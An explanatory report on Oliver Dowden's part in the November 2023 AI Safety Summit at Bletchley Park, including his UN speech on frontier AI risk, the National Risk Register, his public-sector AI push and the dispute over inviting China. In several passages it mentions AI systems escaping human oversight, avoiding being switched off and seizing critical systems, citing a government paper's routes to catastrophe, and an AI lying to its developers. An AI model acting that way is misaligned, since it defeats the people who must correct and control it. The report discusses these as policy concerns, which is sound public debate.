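# Oliver Dowden's role in the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

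## Who ran the summit and what Dowden did there

UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's department ran it. About 150 government leaders and ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society groups took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, chaired one roundtable on the second day.

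The summit's declared subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two of the fears about such models are misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. A misaligned chatbot that its maker can quickly withdraw is a defective product, but people who worry about loss of control fear that withdrawal would fail for some future system.

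The organisers had a broad idea of "safety". Matt Clifford, one of the two people who prepared the summit for Sunak, explained it to MPs six days after the event, in evidence printed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He named two questions: what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and how far their actions match the user's intentions. When the committee's chair pressed him, he agreed that bias in an AI system was also a safety risk.

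### Dowden's post

Dowden has been the Conservative MP for Hertsmere since 2015. He was Deputy Prime Minister from 21 April 2023 to 5 July 2024, according to his official UK government biography, *The Rt Hon Oliver Dowden CBE MP*, and left the post after his party lost the general election. Throughout that time he was also Secretary of State in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments. He had earlier worked on technology policy as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport from February 2020 to September 2021.

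AI policy belonged to a different department, Donelan's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When a House of Lords committee questioned the government about large language models, the witnesses were the Minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and two officials from that department, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

Dowden was responsible for risk in general. The duties listed in the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister* include civil contingencies and resilience (planning for events such as floods, pandemics and attacks), national security, cyber security and economic security. A technology that might help someone mount a cyber-attack or build a biological weapon falls under several of these. In *Risk and Resilience*, a statement to the House of Commons a month after the summit, Dowden (2023) listed "malign AI use cases" as a national threat alongside Russia's war in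 Ukraine, extreme weather and cyber-attacks. That phrase covers people misusing AI but does not obviously cover a system that escapes its operators' control.

Dowden's economic security brief gave him a second reason to deal with AI companies, because it included the law under which ministers screen investments and he spent a good deal of 2023 talking to investors. Both interests appear in the government's quarterly registers of ministers' outside meetings. The register for April to June records a business roundtable on quantum technology and AI that Dowden held on 20 June (Cabinet Office, 2023). His junior minister Alex Burghart had met the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on 18 May to discuss AI risks.

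Dowden's meetings on AI became more frequent in late summer. In August he talked to the technology company Improbable about AI regulation and investment, according to the Cabinet Office register for July to September. In September he held two business roundtables on resilience, economic and cyber security, and AI. He met Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on 21 September to discuss the summit, and the AI company Anthropic on 27 September to discuss "AI and AI risks". Between those two meetings he gave a speech on AI to the UN General Assembly. The registers leave out meetings inside government, so they do not show how much Dowden worked on the summit with Sunak or Donelan.

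### How the summit came about

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. By then he had begun to question the heads of AI companies about danger as well as investment. A TIME article carried by Magzter describes a Downing Street meeting at which he surprised three chief executives by raising the risks, asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to the summit. The UK government's 2025 *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls Sunak "the driving force" behind the event. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs, which had no reason to flatter him, wrote this while assessing a possible conflict of interest.

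Clifford explained the timing to MPs. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected the 2024 models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More money had reliably produced more capable systems, but nobody, including their makers, could predict what a given system would be able to do. Sunak wanted governments to meet before the 2024 models came out.

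The Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team inside government at first called the foundation model taskforce, had begun work earlier in 2023 under Ian Hogarth. Hogarth wrote in its second progress report that Sunak had given it the job of building "an AI research team that can evaluate risks at the frontier of AI", a line quoted in the blog post *On the UK Summit*. He also called the Taskforce, then 18 weeks old, "a start-up inside government". Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technologies in Donelan's department, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the work had £100 million for that financial year and the next. The Taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at the summit.

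Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives for the summit, and they handled the diplomacy. Clifford ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First; Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan opened the formal preparations in early September, and the two men then began talks with other countries and leading AI companies. Clifford told MPs that his shareholders were "not infinitely patient" and that he would leave that Friday, after about ten weeks in the department.

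Dowden plays no role in any of these accounts of the preparations. His absence is weak evidence about what he did in private, but it fits how the posts were divided.

### The two days

The government published the outline in advance, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a programme dated 16 October. Donelan opened the first day. Four roundtables on risk followed:

- misuse of frontier AI, including for biological and cyber attacks
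- unpredictable leaps in capability
- loss of control
- harm from the spread of AI through society, such as election disruption and bias

The loss-of-control session was to cover "whether and how" very advanced AI could escape human oversight, and what tools might monitor or prevent it. Four more roundtables were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The day ended with a panel on AI in education.

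Donelan (2023) told delegates in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* that some AI risks already harmed people and that the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". Taskforce researchers gave demonstrations at the roundtables. In one that Clifford described, a model offered less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested a working-class background.

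The second day was smaller and split into two tracks. Sunak chaired one on testing models before release, attended by companies and what Clifford called "like-minded" countries. Donelan chaired the other, for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's session as leaders from ten countries, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan, and from the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, joined by video, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023).

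The October programme assigned the second day to Sunak and Donelan and left Dowden out.

### The roundtable of 2 November

Dowden chaired one of the day's three roundtables summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It was titled "Priorities for international attention on AI over the next 5 years to 2028", and the government described it as a strategic discussion of priorities for international collaboration and of "the key choices and challenges". Donelan chaired another and co-chaired the third with James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary.

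The published summary runs to five points and fewer than 200 words.

The first is that AI may bring enormous opportunities, and that dealing with the risks will help every community benefit from them. The second lists practical uses: easier access to public services, advances in medicine, and faster planning for and response to climate emergencies. The third is that people need to trust that others are using AI ethically and responsibly, and that without this trust neither the opportunities nor the risks can be handled well. The fourth is a call for investment in skills among the public and inside governments, with the new AI Safety Institute as an example of academia and business working together. The last is a recommendation to involve academia and civil society to gain AI's benefits.

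This is a curious list for a session on international priorities. None of the five points concerns an arrangement between countries or is tied to a year before 2028, and the points are not ranked. The word "risk" appears twice, each time paired with opportunity, but the list includes no specific risks, such as loss of control or misalignment.

That omission may not mean much. The summaries of Donelan's two roundtables that day also omit loss of control, although one specifically mentions deepfakes and disinformation in elections. Delegates had discussed loss of control in a separate session the day before, and the UK government listed it among the harms that participants across the summit thought "particularly pressing". The second-day sessions may have moved on to other subjects.

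The document is also a poor guide to Dowden's own opinions. The government drew up the points in discussion with the chairs, so he presumably had some say in them, but they summarise the discussion without attributing anything to individual speakers. The government said that it was publishing the summaries as chair of the summit and that they were not a UK policy document.

### Other records of Dowden at the summit

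Nobody appears to have published a transcript of the roundtable or a participant's account of what Dowden said in it. The remaining evidence is a list of meetings and a remark to a journalist. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported that the first day's roundtables were closed to the press, and Clifford declined to tell MPs about individual contributions.

The Cabinet Office (2024) register for October to December lists meetings between Dowden and the AI companies Stability AI, Cohere and Scale on 1 November, and Meta and Microsoft on 2 November. It gives no venues, but it gives the same purpose for all five, "AI policy and the UK investment landscape". This suggests that he used the summit, at least in part, to talk to companies about investing in Britain.

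Another entry for 2 November records a roundtable on AI's risks and opportunities, at which Dowden met fifteen organisations from business and civil society. The nine companies among them were the same as in Sunak's testing session, except that xAI was missing. The other six organisations include the Université de Montréal, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms.

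This may well be the roundtable that Dowden chaired, since the date and the presence of academics and civil society both fit. It was probably not part of Donelan's track, which Clifford described as "country-only". But the entry could equally refer to Sunak's session, which Dowden may have sat in on, and the register does not name the chair.

One person from those fifteen organisations, Amba Kak, published her remarks from the day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told government leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room"; the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* gives the number as three. Kak did not name the session or mention Dowden. If he chaired it, he heard an argument about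 concentrated market power that is missing from the five points.

Dowden's only quoted words from the second day concern open-source AI, meaning models released in full for anyone to use and alter. It was among the summit's most disputed subjects. Clifford described both sides to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Supporters value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Dowden leaned towards the supporters. He told Politico, in a newsletter reproduced by OpenUK (2023), an open-technology industry body, that he saw tiny start-ups becoming billion-dollar companies within months thanks to open source. He thought there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way".

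The trade publication AI Business, in an article also reproduced by OpenUK (2023), went on to call him a high-profile backer of the open-source camp. By that it meant a group, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, that thought the summit's attention to existential threats was misguided. Dowden's remark to Politico does not show that he shared this view. He gave a commercial reason for leaving open models alone, and in the quoted words he took no position on whether the threats were real.

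## Dowden's case on frontier AI risk and the objections to it

Dowden made his fullest public argument about AI at the United Nations in September 2023. Seven weeks earlier, he had launched a government planning document in which AI was much less prominent.

### AI in the National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies that could hit Britain. Dowden launched the 2023 edition on 3 August at a port in Hartlepool, where he named energy security as a rising risk, according to the trade publication Professional Security. His foreword to the register mentions AI in one sentence, describing it as a technology that brings opportunities "but also a number of risks".

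Press reports contradicted one another on whether the register included AI. Tech Monitor (2023) and Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported that AI had been added for the first time. But Owen's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (2023) reported that AI had been removed, along with climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (NRR, 2023) mostly supports Owen. AI is not among the 89 risks it assesses, all of which are "acute", meaning discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a bombing. The government had decided to assess chronic risks separately, as these wear down the economy, national security or a way of life over a longer period. AI appears in the three pages that explain this decision, in a list of examples of chronic risks "previously found in the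 NRR". That heading implies that an earlier edition included AI, though the entry on AI, unlike the one on organised crime, does not name one.

Calling the risk "chronic" also oversimplifies slightly. The government wrote that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its examples were an increase in misinformation and, if the country handled the technology badly, a less competitive economy. It did not mention loss of control.

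Because AI was classified as a chronic risk, officials did not write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, or list what responders would need, as they do for acute risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, objected in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that AI could also have acute effects, by making accidents, cyber-attacks and disinformation worse. It wanted the government to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years and to include extreme ones. The Labour MP Darren Jones complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it, Tech Monitor reported. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to deal with AI.

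The government had some grounds for its choice. The register's method looks two years ahead for malicious risks and five for the rest, and it relies heavily on data. There was no record of runaway AI systems from which to estimate the risk. But the separate process was slow. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* came out in July 2025, a year after Dowden had left office. Its entry on AI concentrates on frontier models and covers bias, job losses, disinformation, cyber-attacks and the design of biological weapons, but it too omits loss of control.

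In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that that scenario was in a third document, the technology department's own AI risk register, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July, and its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still lists AI as a chronic risk. Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, gave Parliament the government's accompanying resilience statement, Defence Online (2026) reported.

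### The speech to the General Assembly

Sunak did not attend the General Assembly in September 2023. He cited his schedule, and critics accused him of snubbing the event, according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). Dowden led the British delegation instead, and on 22 September he presented the coming summit to the UN's 193 member states.

In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) called AI "the biggest transformation the world has known". He argued that because the makers of frontier models cannot explain why a model does what it does or predict what it will do, the main risks would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He did not define these terms, but misuse requires a person with bad intentions, and misadventure presumably means accidents. He wanted the summit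 to examine three specific dangers: threats to biosecurity, help for cyber-attackers and "losing control of the machines themselves".

Dowden applauded the companies' voluntary safety commitments but thought competition would push them, and countries too, to go as far and as fast as possible. Their stated aim was superintelligence, which he described as AI meant to surpass human intelligence in every way, and some of their staff thought it was only a few years away. Dowden did not believe that anyone could "hold back the tide". Governments have usually regulated technologies after they were developed, but he wanted them to write the rules for AI while the companies were still building it.

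Five requests are scattered through the speech:

- a shared understanding of the most extreme risks
- testing by outsiders, because tech companies "must not mark their own homework"
- a permanent institution, grown out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, with something to offer other countries
- international meetings more often than once a year
- guardrails and regulation that keep pace with the technology

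The argument for external testing is the best part of Dowden's case. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, nobody can list every forbidden ability in advance, and someone has to examine each model. A company with a product to sell is badly placed to be the only examiner. Dowden added that only nation states could settle the most serious national security concerns. He gave no reason, but much of the relevant knowledge about weapons and attacks is secret.

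Dowden was much vaguer about what should happen after a model did badly in a test. He did not call for licensing, a treaty or a power to stop a release, and he did not say who should write the guardrails. In the race he described, the company would still be under pressure to release the model.

### The case for a pause

Dowden's remark about the tide answered "entreaties" from "some experts earlier in the year". He presumably meant *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one. Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. At the UN, Dowden praised the Taskforce for recruiting him.

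The signatories started from nearly the same premises as Dowden. They too thought that the laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They concluded that development should wait until safety work had caught up, and they pointed out that societies had held back from other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. On this view, governments should step in because the companies are competing. A company that stopped alone would fall behind, but each might accept a halt that also bound its rivals. If a single system could do irreversible harm, rules written alongside the technology might also come too late, even if they were only a few months late.

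Dowden replied that he saw "no future" in which AI did not develop at extraordinary speed, citing the race to develop it as evidence. The race is a good reason to doubt that one company or country could usefully stop alone. It is a weaker argument against a coordinated pause, because Dowden was at that moment asking 193 states to coordinate.

The disagreement is therefore about how much cooperation to expect. A defender of Dowden could say that governments are far more likely to accept tests, which delay a company by a few weeks, than the loss of a lead, and that a secret training run is hard to detect. Dowden did not make this argument in the speech, though it would have helped his case. The leading laboratories did keep training larger models, as he had predicted, but no major government ordered them to stop.

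Some campaigners have since gone further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, urges the government to impose one and to treat such development as an unprecedented security threat. The commentary cites the 2023 summit as a reason Britain is well placed to lead.

### Harms already happening

Other critics thought Dowden and Sunak were worrying about the wrong risks. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter, which the Trades Union Congress helped organise. They objected that the summit focused on remote existential risks and excluded the people AI was already harming, such as workers sacked by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan, and communities under biometric surveillance. They also pointed out that the companies building the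 systems were helping to shape the rules.

This objection applies even if the extreme risks are real. Ministers have limited time, and a company loses little by discussing a hypothetical future system, whereas a rule about hiring software would affect its sales now. Present harms also have identifiable victims, so a regulator can investigate a case, fix a rule and see whether it worked, which is impossible for an event that has never happened.

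Dowden had mentioned present dangers at the UN, listing teenagers hacking bank details, terrorists attacking government systems, criminals deceiving voters with deepfakes and states suppressing their own people. These all involve people using AI maliciously. The signatories were worried in large part about respectable employers, lenders and public bodies using AI for its intended purpose, and he did not address the harms this can cause, such as someone being wrongly refused a loan.

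The two agendas were less opposed in practice than either side suggested. An outside tester can check whether a model is biased as well as whether it gives advice on making weapons, and the summit's programme had room for both. Much of the disagreement was about emphasis and who was invited.

### "Expert consensus"

Dowden answered anyone who might call the warnings science fiction by quoting a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, had published in May 2023. It calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dowden told the assembly that he was no expert himself, but said that governments ignored "this expert consensus at the peril of all of our citizens".

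"Consensus" overstates the agreement that the signatures show. Signing meant agreeing that the risk deserves priority, without taking a position on how likely it is, when or how it might happen, or what to do about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign honestly. The signatories were also self-selected, so their number does not show what proportion of the field agreed.

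Well-known researchers disagreed openly about frontier AI risk. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a split at Bletchley itself, with Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg of Meta at the optimistic end. It also cites Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that energy and water supplies limit this risk.

On 26 October, five weeks after the speech, the Government Office for Science published a paper on frontier AI that undercut the phrase. According to the paper, which LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) quotes, many experts considered an existential threat a "risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. But there was "insufficient evidence to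 rule out" one from future systems that were misaligned or inadequately controlled.

The scientists set out three routes to catastrophe. In the first, a self-improving system able to act in the physical world without oversight works against human interests. In the second, fierce competition leaves a single company in control of several key systems, which then fail. In the third, people gradually hand over control to systems they no longer fully understand and become "irreversibly dependent" on them.

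None of this contradicts the extinction statement, since a person can think a disaster very unlikely and still want governments to make it a priority. Dowden's own risk register depends on that reasoning. It includes a civil nuclear accident because officials rated the impact as catastrophic, even though they put the chance of one at less than 0.2% over five years. Dowden could have made the same argument about AI at the UN, and the October paper would have supported him. The comparison is imperfect because engineers have decades of data on reactors, whereas nobody can yet check the "very low" judgement for AI.

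In January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron read the House of Lords the sentence that Dowden had quoted (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Fairfax attributed it to Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and company chief executives, which is a weaker claim than "consensus" and easier to defend.

### The turn to public services

Five months after the UN speech, Dowden spoke about AI again at Imperial College London and hardly mentioned danger. Sunak had asked him to make Britain a world leader in using AI across the public sector. In *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, published on 29 February 2024, Dowden said AI was "potentially" a "silver bullet" for productivity and services. He cited an estimate from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, that AI could save £24 billion a year, and looked forward to "a smaller state".

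Much of the speech was practical. Dowden announced that the Incubator for AI, a team of 30 specialists he had set up, would grow to 70. Its ten pilot projects included software to detect pharmacy fraud and error, which cost taxpayers £1 billion a year, and a tool to summarise responses to government consultations, which might save £80 million. The Treasury had agreed to fund departments' AI projects only if the departments worked with the team. The Next Web's *For politicians, AI will bring salvation or damnation — but nothing in between* (2024) reports that the government would spend £110 million on AI tools and technical staff, and quotes Dowden on the size of the civil service: "We need to really embrace this stuff to drive the numbers down."

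He said little about risk and did not mention misalignment or loss of control. He said the government would try to eliminate bias, misinformation and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), and that humans would make the decisions while AI gave suggestions and support.

The Next Web accused politicians of swinging between utopia and terror because both make good slogans. As evidence, it contrasted Dowden's speech with a warning days earlier from James Cleverly, by then Home Secretary, that criminals and hostile states could use AI to rig that year's general election. The article does not mention Dowden's UN speech, which might look like better evidence, since he foresaw a threat to humanity in September and a silver bullet in February.

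That reading is unfair to him. He had already told the UN that making AI a success and making it safe were "two sides of the same coin", and that AI could improve or even solve every problem on the assembly's agenda. His Imperial College speech had a different purpose, so the balance between benefits and risks changed. It did not need a passage on superintelligence because it was about hospital appointments and paperwork.

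Dowden's case needed to address dependence on AI more fully. He planned to use AI in benefit claims, immigration cases and the housing of asylum seekers, where the signatories of the October letter would have expected unfair treatment. His safeguard was that a human would make the decisions. But an official who relies every day on a system that even its makers cannot explain may end up approving whatever it suggests. The Government Office for Science had listed growing reliance of this kind among three routes to catastrophe.

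Ministers still argue about the right tone. In October 2026 the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports. Dowden more or less gave both messages in 2023.

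### A forecast about mathematics

One of Dowden's hopeful claims can now be checked. He told the UN that frontier AI would help to answer "at least some" of the great open questions of science "in our lifetimes", and his examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026, a little over three years after the speech.

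His prediction was easy to meet, since it required only "at least some" of a long list to happen within a lifetime. Still, many people in 2023 would have called even that fanciful. The result also supports a premise he shared with advocates of a pause, that AI's abilities would grow very fast, but it isn't evidence about whether people can keep control of such systems.

### Since leaving office

Dowden has said little about AI risk in Parliament since July 2024. On 12 February 2025 an MP asked the Technology Secretary whether he had talked to Elon Musk and the US Department of Government Efficiency about using AI to improve services and cut waste. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025) records the exchange, and Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Dowden* identifies the MP as Dowden. The minister replied that the MP had been "asleep at the wheel". Other MPs used the same session to ask why Britain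 had just refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit.

In May 2025 Dowden asked the Home Secretary about protecting critical infrastructure from hostile states, especially from cyber-attacks. Westminster Brief's *Sir Oliver Dowden* excerpts his contributions from April to November that year, on subjects ranging from football regulation to Gaza. None of the excerpts mention the dangers of AI.

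## The dispute over inviting China

At first the British government seemed to be planning a summit without China. Three days before Dowden's speech to the UN, ministers announced that they would invite China, and he spent part of his trip to New York explaining why.

### How the guest list changed

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, Downing Street said only that "like-minded" countries would attend. Two senior Conservatives disagreed at once, as Devlin reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (2023). Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, thought Britain needed to understand China's AI capabilities better. But Sunak kept to the phrase when a committee of MPs questioned him that summer. The Independent's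 *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reported him saying that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes China and Russia, was a long way off, and that talking to like-minded countries was a sensible start.

James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, was the first minister to act publicly. In July he described AI as a borderless technology that gave nations a shared reason to cooperate, according to Digital Watch's *The UK Foreign Secretary expresses openness to engage in AI governance collaboration*. At the end of August he became the first Foreign Secretary in five years to visit China.

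In September the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Dowden answered for the government in the Commons on 11 September. According to Hansard (2023), he told MPs that cutting off engagement with China entirely was "not a realistic position". He described the policy as protecting national security, aligning with allies, and engaging with China while being clear about disagreements.

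Cleverly announced the invitation eight days later. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". When reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded, he replied that it was an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", as Hughes reported in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023).

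Beijing wanted more than a token place at the summit. The day before the announcement, the state newspaper China Daily published a commentary titled *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

### Dowden's defence of the invitation

Dowden and Cleverly spoke to the Financial Times in New York. "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China," Dowden said. He was "totally clear about the national security implications of China", but he had held "positive conversations" about its involvement, and the government was still working out what form that would take. He expected obvious differences with countries that had "less liberal democratic models" but did not think they were a reason to avoid talks. Cleverly added that nobody could pretend China would not be active in AI.

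Cleverly's argument is the stronger of the two. If a Chinese company builds a dangerous model, people in Britain are exposed to it whatever the British government thinks of the Chinese government. Dowden's point about multilateralism shows only that talks without China would be incomplete, and talks with China can also achieve nothing. Rival governments can share an interest in AI safety without trusting each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, later wrote that no government wants a terrorist to build a bioweapon easily, or a powerful AI system to lie to its developers, whichever country the model comes from.

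There is no sign that Dowden made the decision to invite China. Sunak spoke of the invitation as his own and took most of the criticism for it, Cleverly announced it, and Sunak's two summit representatives negotiated the terms with Beijing. Dowden did not say who his positive conversations were with. His visible contribution was to defend the invitation in public, and his defence carried some weight because he had a record of acting against Chinese technology.

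On 26 October, six days before the summit, Dowden told BBC Radio 4's Today programme that China had accepted. "We do expect them to come," he said in the interview, which LBC reported, but he added that one had to "wait and see who actually turns up". Later that day, Sunak said in a speech at the Royal Society that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, but that he could not promise "with 100 per cent certainty" that China would be there.

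The caution was sensible, because the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips nine days earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. By then, ministers had faced a month of criticism from their own party for inviting China.

### The case against

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, published a letter to him the same day, asking him to reconsider. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes it at length. Truss wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people. She said Beijing had a fundamentally different attitude to AI because it saw the technology as "a means of state control". She added that "no reasonable person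 expects China to abide by anything agreed", given its record on international law.

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, objected to the signal the invitation sent. He told the Daily Mail that China was a threat and that until Britain recognised this, "engaging with them only makes us look weak". HuffPost UK repeated the remark in *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. He also said the government's stance smelled of appeasement, as Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023).

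The two objections support each other. An invitation to a prestigious summit is a reward, and Britain was offering it within days of the spying allegations. Tim Loughton, another Conservative MP under Chinese sanctions, had complained to Dowden on 11 September that Beijing never faced "consequences" for its behaviour in Britain. He cited the Chinese consul general in Manchester, whom he accused of attacking demonstrators and whom the government had not expelled. If Truss was right about promises, Britain could get only a worthless signature in return for the invitation. Cleverly's argument does not answer this, because China's importance to the problem is no reason to expect China to help solve it.

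Ministers replied that they were offering China less than the critics feared. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the talks would cover safety and "absolutely not" innovation, which Britain would share only with allies. He thought it would be unsafe for China and the rest of the world to have different methods of making AI safe. Some in the party who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing accepted this sort of reasoning. One of them, Bob Seely, told the Independent that the invitation was "broadly good news", although China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".

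Seely's worry exposes a weakness in Camrose's distinction. A demonstration that a model can help plan a cyber-attack is safety information, but it also shows a rival what the model can do. How much this mattered depended on what the hosts chose to demonstrate, which they could decide for each session.

### Huawei

Truss also wrote that her concerns about Beijing had been a significant factor in Dowden's decision as digital secretary in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G mobile networks. She called that decision "the correct call then" and said it should have guided the invitations to Bletchley Park. The trade site Telecoms.com printed the passage in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023).

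Dowden had more or less given her this argument in the Commons on 11 September, when she asked him to designate China the largest threat to freedom and democracy. He instead called China a "systemic challenge" and the leading state threat to Britain's economic security, and cited his record as proof that he was tough. He said "I personally took the decisions" on Huawei, Chinese CCTV technology and TikTok, according to Parallel Parliament's *Security Update* (2023). Later in the debate, a former ministerial colleague asked whether he would stay robust on emerging technologies such as AI, and Dowden again cited Huawei as an example of the approach.

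Both overstated Dowden's part. The National Security Council, chaired by the Prime Minister, made the decision on 14 July 2020, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, announced it to the Commons. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

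The official reasons also differ from Truss's and do not include Beijing's attitude to AI. In January 2020 the government decided to keep "high risk" suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network but let them supply up to 35% of the rest, and its cyber-security experts judged the risk manageable. In May the United States cut Huawei off from products based on American chip technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with parts that Britain could not vouch for, and ministers changed the policy.

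American sanctions may not fully explain the Huawei ban. Chatham House attributed it to Huawei's closeness to the Chinese government, and Dowden told MPs in 2023 that, on purely economic grounds, Britain should have kept the equipment. So Truss was probably right that distrust of China was part of the reason for the policy, even if American sanctions determined its timing.

Britain could exclude Huawei from its mobile networks and still invite China to discuss the risks of AI without contradicting itself. A country depends on its mobile network constantly for years and needs the supplier to maintain it. Britain gave itself more than seven years to remove Huawei. A summit delegation leaves after two days, having seen only what its hosts showed it.

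Truss could answer that both decisions depend on whether Beijing can be trusted, and that the answer should not change with the setting. That objection would be serious if Britain had relaxed its own precautions in exchange for a Chinese promise, but it had not. Dowden still treated China as a security risk at the summit itself, telling Bloomberg TV on the first day that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". The decisions are therefore consistent, but that is a modest defence, because a policy of protecting, aligning and engaging is loose enough to fit almost any decision about China, good or bad.

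### What China did at Bletchley

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session, sharing a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He said China would work with Western governments to manage the risks of AI, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that his delegation also asked for developing countries to have a larger voice in governing AI.

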